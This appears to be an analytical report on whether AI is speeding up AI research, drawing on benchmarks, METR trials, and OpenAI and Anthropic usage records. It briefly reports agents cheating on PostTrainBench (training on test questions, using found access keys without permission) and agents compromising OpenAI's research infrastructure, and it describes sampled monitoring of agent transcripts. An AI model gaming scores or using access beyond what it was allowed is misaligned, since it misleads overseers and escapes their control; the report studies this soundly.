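Agents did much better on some individual benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google built a general assistant, while the agent had only one score to raise. An agent's PostTrainBench score doesn't fall if its model becomes worse at everything else, and Lambert says this kind of damage makes the last 1–3% of post-training so hard. So the 89% is only weak evidence that an agent can build a better assistant,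 though it is good evidence that an agent can optimise a given target.

Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already post-trained, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission. Benchmark organisers can look for cheating and disqualify the result, but it would be more harmful in a self-improvement loop, because a company that missed it might build its next model on a change that improved only the score.

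Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is smaller and simpler. The agent edits a single file, the script that trains a small language model. Each version of the script trains a model for exactly five minutes, and the score is how well that model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries another change. A person writes the instructions and leaves the agent running.

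In March 2026, Karpathy reported that an agent had tried about 700 changes in two days and found roughly 20 that helped. Those 20 or so also helped a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed.

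The gains carried over to a larger model. However, both models were tiny by commercial standards, so the doubts that Gundlach and colleagues' work raises about small experiments still apply. A five-minute run would also tend to favour changes that improve the model quickly. The gains were still measured by how well the models predicted text. The agent does not decide what to improve in either autoresearch or PostTrainBench.

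### Experiments with human developers

A company in 2026 is more likely to pair researchers with AI than to have an agent pursue a goal on its own. METR began testing this arrangement in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

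The slowdown result is out of date, since the developers mostly used the coding assistant Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence on AI's usefulness comes from asking people how much time it saves them.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then, some developers were unwilling to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If these were the people and tasks that benefited most, the trial understated the gain. METR decided to redesign the experiment and has also explored other methods, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents (METR, *February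 2026 progress report*, 2026).

A study can avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

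This experiment directly measured one generation of AI making people better at AI development than an earlier generation did. But it was a pilot with a single task, and the goal was very easy to check. If the same gain applied to 80% of a researcher's work and none of it to the rest, the overall speed-up would be 1.55 under Amdahl's law. The experiment also counted hours of human attention, so it doesn't show how much sooner a project would finish when people have to wait for training runs.

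### Code that passes its tests but isn't usable

METR suspected that the 2025 slowdown happened partly because AI's code worked but didn't meet the projects' other standards. For METR's *Research Update* in August 2025, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. They scored its work automatically with tests the human authors had written, then reviewed a sample by hand to decide whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work.

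The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. Of the 15 pieces of work METR reviewed by hand, none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original authors had spent on a typical task. So the work had some value, but much less than the automatic score implied.

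The sample is very small, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR also used a basic harness and suggested that better instructions might have closed some of the gap. But the pattern recurred in a larger comparison reported in *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026). Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. Human contributors would normally revise their work after criticism, but the agents had no chance to.

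These failures concern fairly modest forms of judgment, such as knowing that a project needs documentation, which doesn't require the intuition of a researcher like Alec Radford. But they do show how an AI can meet the goal that a program checks while missing several that aren't checked.

### Does judgment follow?

The gap between AI's skill at checkable work and its research judgment has two possible interpretations. One is that training on checkable tasks mostly teaches skills that don't transfer, so AI could become superb at programming while its research judgment barely improved. The other is that judgment improves too but lags by a fairly steady interval, perhaps a year or two. Lambert's forecast requires something like the first interpretation. If the second is right, the need for human judgment will slow AI research only until AI's judgment catches up.

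AI progress on tasks with results that a program can check may not transfer to other tasks, because reinforcement learning depends on such results. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI finds that several measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. METR's judgment tests and records of real work are consistent with this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% time horizon are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal tasks, and that the gap is growing.

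The gap can grow even if the delay stays constant. Suppose that judgment is always one year behind. If time horizons grow sevenfold a year, the horizon on checkable tasks will be seven times as long as the horizon on judgment tasks. If growth speeds up to tenfold a year and stays there, the ratio rises to ten. By the same arithmetic, a 33-fold gap would correspond to a delay of one and a half to two years at recent rates of growth. The delay in months is therefore the useful quantity, and nobody has measured it well.

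There is also some evidence for a delay, though less of it. METR's two ratings of evaluation design show a large improvement in a year. In 2025, METR's reviewers also saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress towards goals such as documentation, and thought these skills might be improving at a similar pace to core programming, only later. Claude Code's rapid improvement on open-ended coding problems at Anthropic is also consistent with a delay. However, none of this evidence involves choosing a research direction, and two ratings by one organisation's staff are hardly enough to establish a trend.

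Judgment could also improve without transfer, through training on grades from other models or from experts. METR argued in 2025 that if AI judges provide a useful signal on messier tasks, the gap between automatic scores and human opinion is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. Such training should work for documentation, where an expert can recognise good work immediately. For a research programme that takes a year to produce results, an AI judge may only learn to reward proposals that sound convincing.

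An AI company could test directly whether skill at tasks with checkable answers transfers to research judgment. It could take two copies of a model, give one a lot of extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and have both design experiments. Experts would grade the designs without knowing which model produced them. If the extra training improved the designs, that would show that the skill transfers. If only training on expert feedback improved them, progress in judgment would depend on how quickly companies could collect that feedback, and people would remain part of the loop for longer.

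Outside researchers could measure the delay by giving the same judgment tests to each new generation of models and to a group of human researchers. If the delay is steady, scores should climb towards the human level as newer models replace ones that were already strong at long programming jobs. Scores that stayed flat for several years while time horizons kept doubling would be strong evidence for Lambert's view. Two or three model releases would be too few, since an 18-month delay could look like a permanent barrier for most of that time.

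A more demanding test would ask AI and a company's best researchers to predict which proposed experiments will teach the company the most. Each could rank the proposals before the experiments are run, and a year later the company could compare the rankings with its own view of what it learned from each one. It would also have to run some proposals chosen at random, so that the test isn't limited to ideas somebody liked. The test would still miss the rare idea that nobody had proposed, but it would cover the everyday choices that take up much of a research leader's time.

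AI's difficulty with standards that people can recognise and explain, such as clear documentation and maintainable code, seems more likely to be a delay than a lasting limit. The experiments so far provide too little evidence to tell whether the same is true of deciding what to research.

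## Records and surveys of AI use in research and programming

A company's own records of AI use cover whatever its staff wanted done, including vague requests and jobs that turn out to be impossible, whereas controlled tests use tasks chosen in advance. The records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 are the most direct public evidence of how far AI has taken over AI development. However, the companies choose what to release and often use their own models to do the measuring.

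### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Median use of AI among OpenAI's research staff, measured by the text their AI tools produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*. Until June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work, and the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median was $2,400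 a day. These figures measure activity, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full day.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Lambert would expect this, but the volume of text is a poor measure of planning. A decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence that agents do little high-level planning.

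The best evidence that agents save time is a change in what staff do. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Researchers are commonly delayed by waiting for a colleague to fix something, and agents seem to have removed much of that delay.

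The September figures also show that misbehaving agents can slow the loop, a source of friction that Lambert's essay leaves out. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, new security rules for its Astra model cut the chips allocated to Astra-class work by a further 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A company that restricts one line of work will usually find another use for the chips, which limits the slowdown.

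### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI published its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the main results. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

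Agents' success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The high failure rate on inference tasks is surprising because Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with work like making finished models run faster, where results are easy to verify. Writing the code for a large live system may remain hard even when a speed-up is easy to verify. If so, ease of verification alone is a poor guide to where the jagged frontier lies.

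Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. These comments concern the part of research that Lambert expects to stay human, but they are a few people's recollections, and helping to produce an insight could mean anything from running the decisive test to proposing the idea.

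The success rates depend on how OpenAI decides what counts as a success. For its September figures, it had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions, with each task's difficulty based on an estimate of how long a person would need. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. That probably favours well-specified tasks, since it is easier to tell from a session that a program crashed than that a research idea was mediocre. Over the previous six months, staff had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

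Another problem with the trend is that researchers changed what they delegated. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of monitoring tasks and 10% of hard coding tasks, and never improve. If monitoring grows from a quarter of delegated tasks to three-quarters, overall success rises from 22.5% to 47.5%, a slightly larger rise than OpenAI measured. A shift that large within one band of task lengths seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gain.

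The bias could also be in the opposite direction. As researchers come to trust agents, they give them vaguer and harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI said in September that delegating higher-level tasks was becoming more common. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam argues that company records like these contradict the best-known forecasts. At Google, he finds that the 80% horizon converted from ECI scores is 41 times the one on the company's own tasks, a wider gap than the 33-fold one at OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that agents reach 80% reliability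 only on tasks that take a person up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The choice of 80% matters a lot. Fitting a curve like METR's to the success rates in OpenAI's November report gives rough time horizons at both levels.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
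| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fit is crude because it uses two points for each month and extends the curve well beyond them. But its 80% horizon is close to Naam's and supports his claim that this horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131 days on METR's tasks. Agents at OpenAI became much more likely to finish long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

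Naam's essay discusses three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. The gap is still large in a direct comparison, which needs no conversion. The best recent models have a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's well-specified tasks, some 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. Part of the gap could come from differences in how long humans take to do the tasks. A researcher who knows the code will finish a job faster than a newcomer, so the same job may count as shorter inside a company than in an outside test.

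Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reports much higher success rates, including the 76% on open-ended coding problems, but the rates aren't comparable because Anthropic groups tasks by difficulty, not length, and has a Claude model judge whether each session succeeded without corrections. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's and calls this irresponsible. Until Anthropic releases such data, outsiders can't rule out that it is far ahead.

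The third objection is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an unworkable idea work. This objection casts more doubt on Naam's growth rate than on his headline gap. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the same curve fitted to the rest would put the 80% horizon at 17 minutes in March and 33 minutes in October, so it would have nearly doubled in seven months instead of barely changing. But 33 minutes is still a tiny fraction of the benchmark figure, so impossible tasks can't explain most of the gap.

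Agents with a short horizon at 80% success can still be useful for longer work. An agent that succeeds half the time is well worth using if a researcher can quickly see when an attempt has failed. If failures are hard to spot, the researcher has to check everything, which may take up the time the agent saved.

### Does more activity mean more research?

OpenAI's research agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of running time per researcher by the November report, but the number of experiments hasn't kept up. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and that its supply of chips had also grown. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous reader of the November charts, observed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold,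 while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

A shortage of chips would explain this, and so would researchers running fewer but better or larger experiments. If chips are the limit, adding agents will do little until the company buys more hardware. But if agents are helping people choose better experiments, there is real progress that a flat count doesn't measure. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how large the experiments were and how many of them led to a change in the final model.

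### Anthropic's levels of automation

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces Anthropic's index of how much of the work AI has taken over, rather than how often it succeeds. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

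IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

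Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. A rater that reads work records may also miss conversations in which people decided what to do. The share probably did rise, but the jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from the collaborating category to the leading one at once.

The index weights tasks by human working time, so Amdahl's law can roughly estimate the speed-up from the 26% of work that Claude leads. If the weights reflect how long people would need without AI, and the tasks Claude leads now take no human time, research labour is 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubles the speed of the 64% of work at the intermediate levels and leaves the last 10% unchanged, the speed-up is 2.4 times. The intermediate group therefore matters more than the 26%, but its actual speed-up is unknown.

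Human review of Claude's code has already become the next bottleneck at Anthropic. The company responded with an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so relying on it alone would still let serious mistakes through.

Monitoring at Anthropic follows the same pattern on a larger scale. An automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human reviewer. Lambert expects human control to remain a friction, but at Anthropic it already covers only a sample of agents' work and does little to slow the rest.

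### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code. It can still be used to make a rough estimate of how much faster the whole job might go.

Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and interpreting results. AI speeds up only the coding, and engineers then divide their time to get the most done. The result may depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The table shows the result for three values of σ when code output rises eightfold.

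| σ between coding and other work | Required speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The overall gain hardly changes. If code is of little use without other work, people move their time away from coding, and only an enormous speed-up could still produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if code can replace other work, because people then spend nearly all their time on coding. Fixed proportions (σ = 0) are impossible in this model because even if coding took no time, people could do only twice as much of everything else, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

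Taken at face value, the eightfold rise is evidence against a strict bottleneck inside the engineer's own job. This assumes that the new code is worth as much per line as the old. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same function, and half of the code left after adjusting for this has almost no value, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the overall gain is about 1.6-fold. If coding originally took only a quarter of the time, even a true eightfold increase would make the job only 1.7 times as fast, with σ at 1.

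Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful to customers, but they don't count as four years of AI research.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to be cautious about such self-reported estimates, because the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up while it was slowing them down.

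METR had already criticised a smaller survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automating research. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. The March poll had a better sample, but asking more people doesn't correct the error if they all misjudge their speed in the same direction.

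OpenAI instead asked its staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up in return for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer among 101 respondents was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. Someone who believed in a fourfold gain should be willing to give up three-quarters of the team. The surveys covered different companies and models, and people may value colleagues for more than their output. Still, people probably exaggerate less when asked what they would give up than when asked how productive they feel.

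The speed of AI progress also depends on chips, so even an accurate estimate of staff productivity would not be enough to determine it. The disagreement about how to convert productivity into speed of progress is as important as the doubts about the survey. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall speed of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. It puts the requirement at about five-fold, and gives about eight-fold as the figure implied by the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity, a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's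 assumption, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 times on Redwood's.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also used its records to test a modest form of research judgment. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem took a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the AI had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April.

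Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean AI has better judgment. At 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% and 20%, AI would make the better choice more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions were bad ones. The improvement between models is more informative than the score, though it covers only five months and relies on an AI judge that may prefer ideas like its own.

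Another Anthropic project gave agents more freedom. They had to find a reliable way for a weak AI model to train a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, what the strong model would achieve if it trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

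### From delegated tasks to an explosion

Anthropic's index prompted speculation that an intelligence explosion was near. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied in September that people confuse six things: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He argued that none of them amounts to the next.

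At OpenAI, agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive, so delegating a task does not yet mean automating it. Narayanan thinks that automating tasks also falls short of automating a process, because the work that joins the tasks together remains. He expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the essential parts that are hard to formalise. He therefore thinks that even 100% automation of tasks would not cause a sudden break in most intellectual jobs.

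That argument is hard to test because anything AI can't yet do could count as joining work. A company could make it testable by recording the human hours each research project takes from start to finish. If those hours stopped falling while the share of automated tasks kept rising, Narayanan would be right about the bottleneck.

Automation may also fail to speed up progress. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, since people who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He thinks it is too early to say whether AI companies will have the same problem. They have an advantage over most sciences because they can test each new model within weeks, although test scores can rise without the kind of progress that matters later.

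Faster progress isn't necessarily recursive. A company that automates its debugging works faster from then on, but the process is recursive only if the next model speeds it up further. Narayanan expects even a recursive loop to fall short of superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are outside the AI.

Unlike Lambert, Narayanan doesn't rely on AI remaining jagged. His research on agents found limits in their creativity and judgment, but he leaves these out of his argument because developers might overcome them soon. He also welcomes the human bottleneck as a way of keeping people in control, and thinks a fully closed loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

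Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on flashes of genius and mostly consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, the company says, people who spend their time only on direction can steer far more work, and its evidence still implies "compounding acceleration". The claim that people could steer far more work is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the acceleration would compound. If setting direction takes 5% of the original work and people must keep doing it, automating everything else makes research at most 20 times faster. That would be an extraordinary change, but it would happen only once. For the gains to compound, each new generation of AI would have to reduce the human share of the work again or make better use of it.

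### The precedent of ordinary software

Narayanan bases his default expectation for AI research on commercial programming. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still employ programmers. They release software somewhat faster, but he finds it unclear whether users are better off.

Two studies from 2026 measured different stages of software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

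These results are consistent if coding is only part of producing software. If the same developers did 2.8 times as much coding and released 1.3 times as much software, Amdahl's law implies that coding originally made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Design, testing and decisions about what to release would be enough to limit the increase in releases, even if the extra code were good. A weakness specific to the first study is that developers whose managers demand twice as many changes can comply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

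An AI company can use a better training method in its next model without waiting for anyone to download it, whereas a software company gains little from a new feature unless customers want it. This difference favours the feedback loop. However, testing a training method may tie up thousands of chips, far more than most new software features need, and this weakens the loop.

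## Measured speed of AI progress

An AI company can write eight times as much code and run thousands of agents without producing better models any sooner. To find out whether the feedback loop is speeding up progress, researchers have to score successive models on one scale and check whether the scores are rising faster than before. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI then published a record of how well its models predict text, and METR calculated that this ability has improved about seven times faster since early 2026. The two measurements track different things, and neither isolates how much AI contributed to the speedup.

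### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the team used Anthropic's own scores for the unreleased models because it did not ask to try them.

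The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis, for example by changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

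Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4 estimate is probably the better guide in the first case, but the estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be more reliable in the second.

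Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", but METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. The judgment also draws on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow METR to publish. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

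The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

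### What caused the speed-up

Training with more computing power usually produces a better model, but Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier trend includes that benefit. Computing power would have to grow faster than before to make the trend steeper. METR examined Anthropic's figures for the computing power used in training, including separate figures for different parts of training, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

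Anthropic was also adding researchers before October 2025, so the same test applies to hiring as an explanation for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's guess to estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast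 had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Most of this effect comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic withheld

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that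 conflict had reviewed the person's work.

The redactions matter most for judging the causes. Outsiders can argue about the AECI scores because METR published them, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR has some incentive to be gentle with a company whose cooperation it needs, but it criticised the redactions even though it acknowledges that doing so could jeopardise its future access.

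*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Lambert's expectation that friction will soon grow. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how it tested for them. Some bottlenecks would be hard to see in advance. For instance, if the human share of the work capped the speed-up at ten times, a company that had only doubled its speed would still be far from the limit.

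### A jump, a steeper slope or both

METR's chart includes few models, and different trend lines fit it reasonably well. One reading is that Anthropic made a single large advance with its Mythos models and then continued at the old pace. A lasting increase in the pace could also explain today's scores, but it would imply much faster progress next year. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, so a return to the old pace would bring about half as many points next year as the recent trend would.

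Mowshowitz thinks the scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they keep rising at the faster rate. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

A jump followed by a steeper slope also fits METR's data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. With a jump at the first Mythos model, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks later, to give staff time to make use of the new model, the ratio is 1.69. On this reading, the underlying speed-up is real but somewhat smaller than METR's main figure.

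Anthropic's account of the first Mythos model supports the claim that progress jumped. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The post adds that Anthropic probably used more computing power. That is compatible with METR's finding about compute, since one unusually large training run can improve a single model without changing the average growth rate of a company's compute. If Anthropic is right, Mythos is evidence of what people could still do in early 2026, and its own contribution to AI research can be judged only from the models that came after it.

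The smaller Opus models have improved even faster. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's chart rises by 34.8 points a year, and at that rate Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suspects that Opus is partly catching up by learning from Mythos's output. Such catch-up would raise the measured slope only temporarily.

dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice that rate. If so, the slope is still getting steeper. On a scale like AECI, where a straight line already means exponential growth, that would be faster than exponential. But the error bars are wide, and dprkay allows that the apparent bend could be noise. The index may also tend to produce straight lines, since people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

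### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

The timing of the speedup suggests that AI agents had little to do with it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score across the industry began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began using much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused either change.

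The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. OpenAI's ECI slope roughly doubled and its models took over the frontier, while Anthropic's slope didn't change. In late 2025, Anthropic's slope roughly doubled from a slightly higher base, and its models took over the frontier. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the two accelerations did not multiply into a fourfold one. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same reinforcement-learning gain arriving later.

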